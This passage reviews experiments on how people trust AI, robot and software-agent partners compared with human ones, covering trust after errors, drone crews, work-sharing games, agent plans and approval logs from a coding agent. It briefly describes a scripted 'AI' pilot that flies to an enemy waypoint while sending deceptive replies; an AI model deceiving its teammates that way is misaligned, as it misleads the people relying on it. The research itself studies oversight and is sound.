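People rated machines as less competent than humans who performed equally well, the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts. Appearance may explain much of this gap. The gap was −0.61 in studies where the two partners looked different and −0.17, which was not significant, where they looked the same. It was also larger for robots (−0.67) than for virtual agents (−0.23). People may doubt a small robot's abilities because of how it looks.

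In one of the soldier-detection experiments, the students expected the machine to make fewer errors than a person. Dzindolet and colleagues told them they would get advice on 200 photographs from either the contrast detector or the previous participant, and that this aid was not perfect. On average, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors (93% right) and the previous participant about 46 (77% right). Guessing would have produced about 100 errors. The researchers call the students' higher expectations of the detector a "bias toward automation", but note that earlier researchers had found negative expectations of automation, citing a 1973 survey.

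The human adviser in that experiment was only another student. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays and told participants that their advice came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, the AI system second and the novice least, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. In both experiments people expected more from a machine than from a beginner, but whether people prefer the machine depends on which human they compare it with.

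Whether the perfect automation schema holds also depends on the task. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a series of experiments that began with a complex categorisation task of a kind that AI has recently been used for. The schema did not hold in that task, so the researchers switched to one more like the task in which others had found it.

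In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), participants solved chess puzzles in one study and designed a truss, a load-bearing framework, in the other. They all worked with an AI system, but some were led to believe it was a person. Those who knew it was AI accepted its decisions more often.

For chess this makes sense, because programs have been better than the best human players for decades. The label "AI" is therefore evidence of ability, just as an X-ray expert's title is, and people can reasonably use such evidence when they have seen little of a partner's work.

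Participants accepted more of their teammate's decisions when they knew it was AI, but the label did not improve joint results. Those results depended on how well the teammate performed, not on whether participants thought it was human or AI. Accepting more decisions helps only when those decisions are better than the person's own, and the label does not help people tell which ones are.

### After an error

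Rieger and colleagues also tested how trust changed after failures by giving each participant perfect advice, then imperfect advice, then perfect advice again. Trust ratings, estimates of reliability and trusting behaviour all rose, fell and recovered. Participants were about equally forgiving whether they thought the adviser was an AI system, an expert or a novice.

Rieger, Manzey and colleagues call their finding the imperfect automation schema, which they define in a glossary entry as consistently lower trust in AI than in human experts, with the same loss and recovery of trust after a failure. This fits the social-actors account of how trust changes after an error, but not its account of how much people trust AI beforehand.

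In other experiments, people did react differently to errors by machines than to errors by humans, but the direction of the difference varied. In *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. In one of the three experiments, participants had to guess the next number in a sequence. Trust held up better the more human-like the adviser was, particularly when people were more uncertain, as Madhavan and Wiegmann's argument predicts.

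De Visser and colleagues also had the advisers try to repair trust as a person would, which largely removed the differences between them. The machine's disadvantage therefore seems to depend partly on how it behaves after an error, which designers can change.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found the opposite. In a simulated search of an office building by robot vehicles, participants looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs in video clips, with recommendations from two teammates. After a teammate had made an obvious error, people were less likely to agree with its recommendation if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot.

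The results may conflict because the experiments involved different kinds of error. People may excuse a human adviser whose advice gradually gets worse, because they expect human judgment to be imperfect. But they may think a person who misses something obvious is careless, and attribute the same mistake by a robot to a poor camera. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Failures of ability, benevolence and integrity

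Most of these experiments involve partners who get things wrong, but a partner can also be selfish or break a promise. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) tested all three kinds of failure, using Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity. Forty-four people played a version of the trust game for real money. Each started with $50 and lent a partner between $1 and $13 in each of five rounds. The partner earned money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze and then chose how much to give back.

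The partner was either a person, who left for another room after being introduced, or a small humanoid robot that stayed near the participant. The partner's runs were recordings in both cases. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways:

- Ability: it ran into buildings and searched areas without any boxes.
- Benevolence: it mostly collected red boxes, which earned money only for itself.
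- Integrity: it ran well but returned less than it had promised, for no apparent reason.

The participant got the same amount back in all three cases, so any difference in trust would come from the reason for the loss. Ratings of the partner's ability fell most after the clumsy runs, but the kind of failure otherwise made no significant difference. Ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity all fell, then partly recovered after the partner made amends in the last round. The ratings were much the same for the robot and the human.

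People lent about the same amount to the human and the robot before the failures, but more to the robot afterward. Loans fell as the game went on. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted that people would lend more to the robot at first and then cut their loans to it more sharply if it failed in ability or integrity, but they found neither effect.

They conclude that participants trusted the robot more to earn them money, whichever kind of failure people had seen. Another possibility is that people lent the human less as a punishment, in which case the loans reflected anger as well as trust. The robot also stayed in the room, moving and talking, while the human was out of sight. Some participants may have been puzzled by a robot that kept money it had no use for.

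After clumsy runs, people rated the human's integrity higher than the robot's, and after broken promises they rated the robot's higher, but this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people may expect a robot to perform without errors, and may not think it can betray them. They warn that their sample was too small, with only about seven people for each combination of partner and failure. In an earlier experiment that held ability constant, they found that trust fell just as much with a machine as with a human when the partner returned less than expected.

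### Trust in a new colleague

Besides ability and integrity, people may trust a colleague because they feel the colleague cares about them. Organisational researchers call this affective trust and distinguish it from cognitive trust, which is confidence in someone's competence and reliability. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, compared both kinds of trust in an online experiment with 127 people, most of them students.

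Participants imagined working as a marketing expert on a team organising an author's book tour. They read that "Dawn" would replace the team's data analyst, who had moved to another project. All participants saw the same skills, award and praise from colleagues in Dawn's portfolio, but 59 read that Dawn was an AI system and 68 read that Dawn was a human. They rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| | AI teammate | Human teammate |
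|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 |

The differences in trustworthiness and affective trust were significant, but the difference in cognitive trust was not. People seem to have accepted the portfolio as evidence of competence whether it described a human or an AI. One statement measuring affective trust was about being able to talk freely about difficulties and knowing that team members "will want to listen". A participant could give an AI colleague a low rating because she doubts that it wants anything, even if she is happy to work with it.

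Georganta and Ulfert also found no difference in behaviour, but their measure was unlikely to detect one. Participants chose how the team should respond to two situations, for example by letting a supervisor hand out the tasks (low trust), letting members choose their own (medium) or deciding together (high). These options concern how a whole team should make decisions, so someone could prefer a supervisor without doubting Dawn. The average score was only 0.58 out of 4, so very few people chose the high-trust options. The choices were also almost unrelated to the trust ratings, with correlations between −.07 and −.12.

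The participants never met Dawn or performed a task, so the results are about first impressions of a colleague who was only described to them. Affective trust usually grows as people spend time together, and the AI colleague's disadvantage might shrink or grow once people have worked with it.

### Responsibility

People hold machines less responsible than humans for what happens. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the difference was about half a standard deviation, but it came mostly from studies in which people imagined a situation. The difference was −0.63 in those nine studies, compared with a nonsignificant −0.19 in the three in which people dealt with a partner in real time. With so few live studies, it is hard to know how much less people would blame a real machine.

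Zhou and colleagues worry that a person paired with a machine may end up carrying too much of the responsibility. Skitka found that students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto an aid made more errors. Both can be true, because a person can leave the checking to a machine and still blame herself, or be blamed by others, when it fails.

A wish for someone accountable might also explain a result by Pearson and colleagues (2016), who had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy after an automated tool and a human gave conflicting advice. People trusted the human more when they saw more risk. They trusted the tool less when their workload rose, whereas the overloaded Army aviators accepted more automation. These results could have other explanations, such as a belief that humans are better at judging danger.

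### What people feel they owe a partner

With a human partner, trust can go both ways, and people may care whether the partner trusts them. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) tested whether this affects how people share out work. In two simulated process-control experiments, operators could hand tasks to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a human partner. Operators' trust in either partner was related to how much they handed over, and the relationship had the same form but was weaker with a human.

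The second experiment suggested why. How trustworthy operators thought they seemed to their partner had an important influence on how they divided the work when the partner was human, but not when it was automated. For example, an operator might keep a pump under her own control so that a colleague doesn't think she is avoiding work, but she wouldn't have that worry with an automatic controller. So if she gives a human partner less work than a machine, she may still trust the human just as much.

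A sense of duty could also make people rely on a human less than on a machine, even if they trusted both equally. In the soldier-detection experiments, students whose aid was another person more often cited fairness as a reason for relying on themselves than students with the detector did. They may have felt it was less fair to be paid for another student's work than for a machine's.

Zhou and colleagues report that people gave less to machines than to humans in dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. People also adapted less to a machine's point of view in joint tasks. But in strategic games, where each player's earnings depend on both players' choices, they played about the same way with either partner. People seem as willing to depend on a machine as on a human, but seem to feel less need to be kind to it.

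People may still feel they owe machines something. Zhou and colleagues cite research on a computerised ball-tossing game in which other players left one player out. Participants tried to make up for this when the excluded player was a machine, though less than they did for a human.

In the trust game, a participant who sends less to a machine than to a person may not care whether the machine benefits. Comparing the amount sent with the amount given in a dictator game, where the partner cannot send anything back, would help separate trust from generosity.

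### The same text from a person or a language model

Researchers have begun to make similar comparisons with language models, the systems behind current chatbots. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment and an online survey in which people read health information written by humans or by a language model. The researchers labelled some of the texts with the wrong author. The table shows the average trust ratings from the laboratory experiment.

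| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by a language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted the same text slightly more when they thought a human had written it, by an average of 0.13 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This difference is at the top of the range that Zhou and colleagues found for stated trust in older machines.

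The actual author affected ratings more than the label did. People rated the language model's texts 0.23 points higher on average than the human ones, whichever label they carried. The model's texts probably seemed better in some way, so this is not a comparison of partners with equal performance. But it shows that a difference in the writing can outweigh a modest preference for human authors, and that readers may trust a language model most when they mistake it for a person.

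The laboratory and online survey results followed the same pattern, but they are trust ratings and don't show that people would follow the advice.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found a larger gap in an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments. People rated their trust in a commenter who was labeled as a human, an AI system or a combination of both, or who had no label. Average trust was 3.69 for the human label and 2.93 for the AI label. The mixed labels fell in between, at 3.39 for "Human+AI" and 3.06 for "AI+Human", so the order of the names seems to have mattered.

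People who were not told the source gave an average rating of 2.83, about the same as for the AI label. The human label therefore seems to have raised trust, rather than the AI label lowering it. However, people in 2026 may assume that an unlabelled comment comes from an AI system, which would make the unlabelled condition useless as a baseline. Asking participants who they thought had written the comments would help decide between these explanations.

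The trust ratings may also measure something broader than trust, since they correlated at .89 with participants' overall evaluation of the commenter. If the arguments were faulty, the extra trust that the human label produced was also undeserved, and a reader who trusted both kinds of commenter equally little would have been better calibrated.

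## Trust in agent teammates during complex tasks

The partners in the last section mostly gave advice or made a single choice, and participants decided whether to go along with it. In longer tasks, people need what an agent teammate produces before they can do their own part. Suppose a crew of three uses a drone to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone and the photographer takes the pictures. If the pilot is a software agent, the navigator decides whether to send the next waypoint before the pilot asks for it, whether to check its airspeed or wait for it, and what to do if it turns the wrong way. She rarely has an answer to accept or reject.

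An agent also has to be more reliable when a task has linked steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of a ten-step task right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Someone could therefore sensibly delegate any single step to an agent but not the whole task.

### Which acts count as trust

An act is evidence of trust only if it involves a risk, a real choice and uncertainty about the agent. The acts below can meet all three conditions, but each also has common causes other than trust.

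| Act | What suggests trust | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over part of the task | Giving the agent work one could do oneself | Dislike of the work, lack of time |
| Monitoring | Looking less often at what the agent is doing | Being too busy to look |
| Sharing information | Sending it unasked, on the assumption that the agent will use it well | The agent cannot work without it |
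| Waiting | Holding back one's next step until the agent has finished | Having nothing else to do |
| Taking back control | Leaving the agent alone when one could step in | Not noticing a problem, or not knowing how to step in |

People may take back control from an agent even when their trust in it has not fallen. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, discuss robots that help search dangerous places and argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand rather than as much as possible. In their example, a robot must either keep watching a building or help a civilian leave. A rescuer who was happy to let it search rooms may take over at that point because the decision requires more trust than the search did. Webb and Hunt also suggest estimating trust during a mission from how closely people and robots synchronise their movements, which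 would work only for agents that move around with people.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Researchers at Arizona State University have used a simulated drone crew like the one above in several experiments. Two participants act as navigator and photographer and exchange text messages with a pilot they believe is software. The pilot is actually a trained experimenter in another room, who uses a script and a restricted vocabulary. This Wizard of Oz method lets the researchers make the "agent" fail in the same way for every team.

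In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues ran 30 teams through five missions. The first mission went normally, and the other four included failures, such as blank displays or a pilot that flew to an enemy waypoint while sending deceptive replies. Participants rated their trust in both teammates after the first and last missions. Two observers counted the messages in which one teammate gave another information without being asked.

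Participants volunteered more information to both partners after failures, although the increase in what the photographer sent to the pilot fell just short of significance. The navigator sent the most to the pilot. Yet participants then trusted the pilot less than their human colleague. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that volunteering information could serve as a measure of trust, but participants volunteered more to the pilot as their trust in it fell. They may have done so because the pilot could not fly without the navigator's information. They may also have been trying to keep a bad pilot on course.

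This experiment compares a human teammate with a supposed machine, the pilot, but the two had different jobs and only the pilot misbehaved on purpose. The pilot also never volunteered information. We would therefore expect people to trust it less even if they judged their teammates by conduct alone. An all-human crew with an equally erratic pilot would have been a fairer comparison.

In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues followed 22 crews, none of them all-human, through ten 40-minute missions over two sessions a week or two apart. Photographers at first trusted the agent pilot more than navigators did, but their trust fell by the end of the second session, and the difference disappeared. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers learned more about the pilot because they had to negotiate altitude and airspeed with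 it, whereas navigators mostly gave it instructions. If so, two people on the same team can reach different levels of trust in the same agent because they see different parts of its work in their roles.

They also looked for trust in the way people addressed the pilot. They counted "he", "please" and "sorry" as treating the pilot like a person, and "it" as treating the pilot like an object. The overall tests found no reliable change over the missions. Some pairs of missions differed, but ten missions and two measures allow 90 such comparisons, and four or five would look significant by chance.

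### Sharing work with a silent partner

Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, measured trust by how much work people left to an agent. A player and an agent had to transcribe a set number of recorded words between them, and each chose how many to do without knowing the other's choice. Each lost one point for every word they transcribed themselves. If together they transcribed at least the required number, they split a reward of 1.75 points per required word.

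When the team has ten words to do, each partner's share of the reward is 8.75 points, and each word a player does takes one point off her gain. If she and the agent each do five, she gains 3.75. If she does seven to be safe and the agent still does five, she gains 1.75 and two words are wasted. If she does four and the agent does five, the team fails and she loses four points. An extra word is worth doing if it has more than about an 11% chance of preventing failure (1 divided by 8.75).

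The researchers analysed data from 200 online participants. In the first game, 98 of them worked with an agent that did at least half of every task, and 102 worked with one that did less than its share at least once and tended to take advantage of hard-working partners. Everyone then played five rounds with the same kind of new agent, so any difference between the groups in the second game came from their experience with the first agent.

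After one round with the new agent, people whose first partner had been good rated their trust at 4.33 out of 5, and the others rated theirs at 4.11. This gap shrank as the game went on. The two groups did about the same share of the work in the first round, but in the second, people with a good first partner did 53% and the others did 59%. The difference remained in the last round (52% against 58%). Over the whole game, the others' teams completed 3.6 unnecessary words, compared with 1.8 for teams whose player had started with a good partner. The others also earned fewer points, about 10.6 compared with 14.5.

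The caution may have lasted partly because it was self-confirming. The new agent predicted how much the player would do and did the rest. When a wary player did more than half, the agent cut back, so she had no evidence that it would have done its share. The game shows how a bad start can lead partners who cannot talk to waste effort. It had no human teammates, though, so people might be just as slow to relax with a new colleague after working with a lazy one.

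### Missions with ranked agents, and a pursuit

In Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in missions of up to 40 seconds, with an agent recommending routes. The agent had a human or a machine face and a rank of one, two or three stars, while the participant always had two. Accepting a recommendation counted as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or steering by hand counted as no trust. All the agents made the same number of errors, and none was presented as human.

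Participants accepted recommendations in 21% of 8,195 decisions. For an easy mission with passengers, the researchers' model implies an acceptance rate of about 31% when the agent has three stars and a human face. The rate rises to 41% if the agent has one star instead, and falls to 23% if it has a machine face instead.

But the effect of rank is doubtful. When asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, participants gave all six kinds nearly the same score, and Gall and Stanton advise caution. Their analysis also seems to have treated the 8,195 decisions as independent, although only 31 people made them, which makes chance differences more likely to appear statistically significant.

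Difficulty had a larger effect than rank. In hard missions, with up to eight aircraft instead of four, the model's estimate falls from 31% to about 16%. Overloaded Army aviators accepted more automation, but that automation took over a whole task. Here people had to read and click on each recommendation, so busy people may have ignored many for lack of time.

In *“Good Enough” Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) had 104 people chase a moving target with two AI agents of varying reliability. Reliability affected performance partly through trust and partly through people's awareness of the situation, and lower reliability sometimes had unintended benefits. Because both teammates were AI agents, the experiment cannot show whether people would have depended on human teammates in the same way.

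### A spacecraft with an all-human control

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, did include all-human teams. Three people in virtual reality steered a spacecraft through a series of rings, each controlling one kind of movement and seeing only part of the view. Ten teams had three participants. Another 12 had two participants and "Alice", whom the experimenters introduced as an advanced AI system. Alice was in fact a human expert at the task, so these teams should have had an advantage.

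Teams made up of two participants and the agent Alice passed through significantly fewer rings than all-human teams. Smaller rings made the task harder. The teams with Alice also talked less, and their two human members moved their controls more often than those in all-human teams, although Alice moved hers about as often as a human third member did. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

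| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rings passed with "AI" | 0.3 (not significant) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| More control movements, first participant | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| More control movements, second participant | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that participants were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, and that this and the reduced talking hurt performance. The extra movements were most pronounced on the easy and intermediate levels, but they did little harm on the easy level. They may also be a result of poor flying, because a ship that is off course needs more corrections. The reduced talking cannot explain the whole gap, since teams with Alice also did worse in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

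Over the three sessions, participants reported trusting Alice more and thinking better of her, but their teams still lagged behind the other kind of team. Stated trust again did not match behaviour. The two kinds of team took part in separate phases of the experiment, so differences between the groups of participants may have contributed to the result.

### How trust spreads

A team member's failure can affect trust in its other functions, in other members or in the team as a whole. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust did not spread to separate components, and the drone crews behaved similarly. According to an earlier analysis that Cohen and colleagues cite, trust in the pilot declined when the pilot failed but not when the crew's displays failed.

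Trust in one agent also carries over to the next, as the transcription game showed, though the difference in initial ratings was only about a third of a standard deviation. Webb and Hunt expect this to matter most in emergencies, when people must immediately work with robots they have never seen. Such teams depend on "swift trust", which people base on prior experience and beliefs, such as earlier dealings with the fire service that supplied the robot. This reasonably extends research on human teams, but they offer it as part of a framework, not as an experimental result.

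There is less evidence on whether an agent's failures damage trust between the humans. Bhatti and colleagues report in their results that navigators trusted photographers less after the failures, but their abstract and discussion describe trust between humans as rising. Either is plausible, since a shared crisis may bring two people together, but a navigator who gets bad photographs because the pilot failed may blame the photographer.

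### Plans that look right

Agents built on language models often write a plan and then carry it out, so a person can step in at either stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of intervention with 248 online participants and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current agents use. The assistant did six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plans, some could approve or replace each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

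The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the two groups that could not edit plans, so everyone in them saw the same plans. The last column comes from the group that could only watch.

| Task | Researchers' grade for the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
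| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 85% | 98% |
| Planning a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share that trusted the correct ones. He and colleagues attribute this to plausibility, because even the flawed plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. Their calibration score is slightly too harsh in one respect, since it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake although that plan usually worked. But trust did not follow the results either. In the trip task, for example, the plan was fine, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request.

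Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once. Their interventions repaired some errors and introduced others. Approving or replacing actions raised the share of correct results on the trip task from 6% to 23%, but editing the plan for the alarm task, which was already correct, lowered the share from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, participants who could both edit plans and change actions got 56% right, compared with 54% under full automation, and they found the work more demanding.

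These controls made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the assistant. The number of overrides therefore depends partly on what the interface prompts people to do. The experiment had no human assistant for comparison, and people may well approve a colleague's neat but faulty plan just as readily.

### Silencing an agent in advance

*AI, Take the Wheel* recorded two kinds of reliance by the same people during quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, which picked their AI partners from 16 agents before each round. In the part of the game described earlier, teams gave their own answer and then saw the agents' answers. In tossups, an agent could buzz and answer by itself. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an agent beforehand, and one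 did so immediately after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ.

Leaving an agent unmuted is blind delegation. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than the researchers estimate they would have earned by leaving the agents on. They captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how every agent would perform. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team muted it.

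Only 9% of muting decisions came at the ideal moment, and 73% came too late. The researchers interpret the late decisions as over-reliance, but a team has to see some errors before it can tell that an agent is bad. The 18% that came early were 9.8 questions early on average, which suggests that some teams gave up on an agent after a poor start. The researchers also report that muting came 3.4 questions early on average overall. This does not fit their other figures, because the early decisions alone would make the average less than two questions early.

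Once teams could see the agents' answers, they adopted one 96% of the time when they had no confident answer of their own. This is not evidence that they trusted the agents more as advisers than as players, because a team without an answer risked nothing by adopting one, whereas a wrong buzz could hurt the team. Muted agents still gave advice, so a team could reject an agent's judgment about when to buzz and still use its knowledge, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. Only the agents could be muted, so the tournaments do not show whether players would have silenced an equally rash human.

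### Approval and interruption in real use

Developers of AI agents can log the same kinds of decision in ordinary work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, can approve its actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), a report on a study by Anthropic, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026), though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

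People who interrupt an agent more often do not necessarily trust it less. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but someone who lets it run has to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble.

The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that the default settings required approval of each action, so some users may have taken time to set the program up as they liked. People who disliked the agent probably also stopped using it, so users with many sessions would tend to be the more trusting ones.

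Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. It suggests that manual review can become a habit, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure supports the company's case for a mode that asks less often, but does not by itself show whether people read the requests. If 20 of 1,000 requests were harmful, two users who each refused 30 would both have a 97% approval rate, even if one refused all the harmful requests and the other refused none of them.

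| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 18 of 20 | about 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 12 of 980 | about 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The inattentive user here refuses requests at random. We can tell the two apart only if we know which requests were harmful, as with the alarms and the weld inspections.

Trust, habit and fatigue should also produce different approval patterns. If users approve because they trust the agent, they should approve less often after it makes a serious mistake or when a command could delete something important. If approval is a habit, it should become faster over the weeks and hardly depend on the content of the request. Fatigue should build up during a long session and ease after a break. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week on Claude Code,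 so all three could develop. None of the published approval and interruption rates separates them. Users who can undo the agent's changes or test the code afterwards also risk little by approving, so they may not need much trust.

The new default will make the logs harder to interpret. Previously, users had to choose to turn automatic approval on. Now a user who leaves it on may trust the agent or may never have looked at the settings, much like the operators who stayed in whatever mode they were in.

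### Complexity and the difference between human and agent partners

Laboratory comparisons find little difference in trusting behaviour when human and AI partners perform equally well, though Georganta and Ulfert found that people placed less affective trust in an AI colleague. The difference might be larger in complex work, where people have to coordinate, exchange information and recover from each other's mistakes. Of the experiments in this section, only the spacecraft experiment compared all-human teams with supposed human-AI teams at several levels of difficulty.

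In that experiment, the performance gap was clear only on the harder levels. But the researchers tested each level separately, which does not establish that the gap grew with difficulty. The levels differed in the size of the rings, not the number of linked steps. The researchers also recorded only performance and control movements, neither of which is a direct measure of trust. Still, the result suggests that believing a partner is an AI system can disrupt a team even when the partner is a human expert.

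The claim that complexity itself widens the difference in trust is an inference, though a plausible one. The synthetic pilot never volunteered information, which hurts a team more when its members depend on one another. But the difference in trust would then come from poor teamwork, and people would have reason to distrust a human who behaved the same way. The transcription game, the ranked missions, the plans, the quiz and the coding logs had no human in the agent's place, so they cannot show whether people treat agents differently. Researchers could test the inference by giving the same scripted partner a human or an AI label, varying the number of steps that depend on it, and recording when people hand over work, check it and take it back.
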